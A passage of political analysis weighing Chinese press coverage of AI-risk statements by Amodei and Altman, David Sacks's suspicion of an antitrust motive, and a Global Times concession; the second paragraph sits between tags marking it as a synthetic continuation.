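Chinese writers have mostly quoted the accusations, which these speakers would be expected to make. The concessions support taking the danger seriously and accepting some outside checks. Some of them may go against the speakers' interests less than they seem to. Sacks suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing safety partly to win an exemption from antitrust law, which would give Altman a reason to agree with Amodei.

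The concession in *Global Times* needs similar care, because Beijing wants to help write international AI rules and would struggle to do that while calling the risks imaginary. But the newspaper was attacking Amodei and could have dismissed his fears as invented, as Li Yong nearly did in its English edition three days later.
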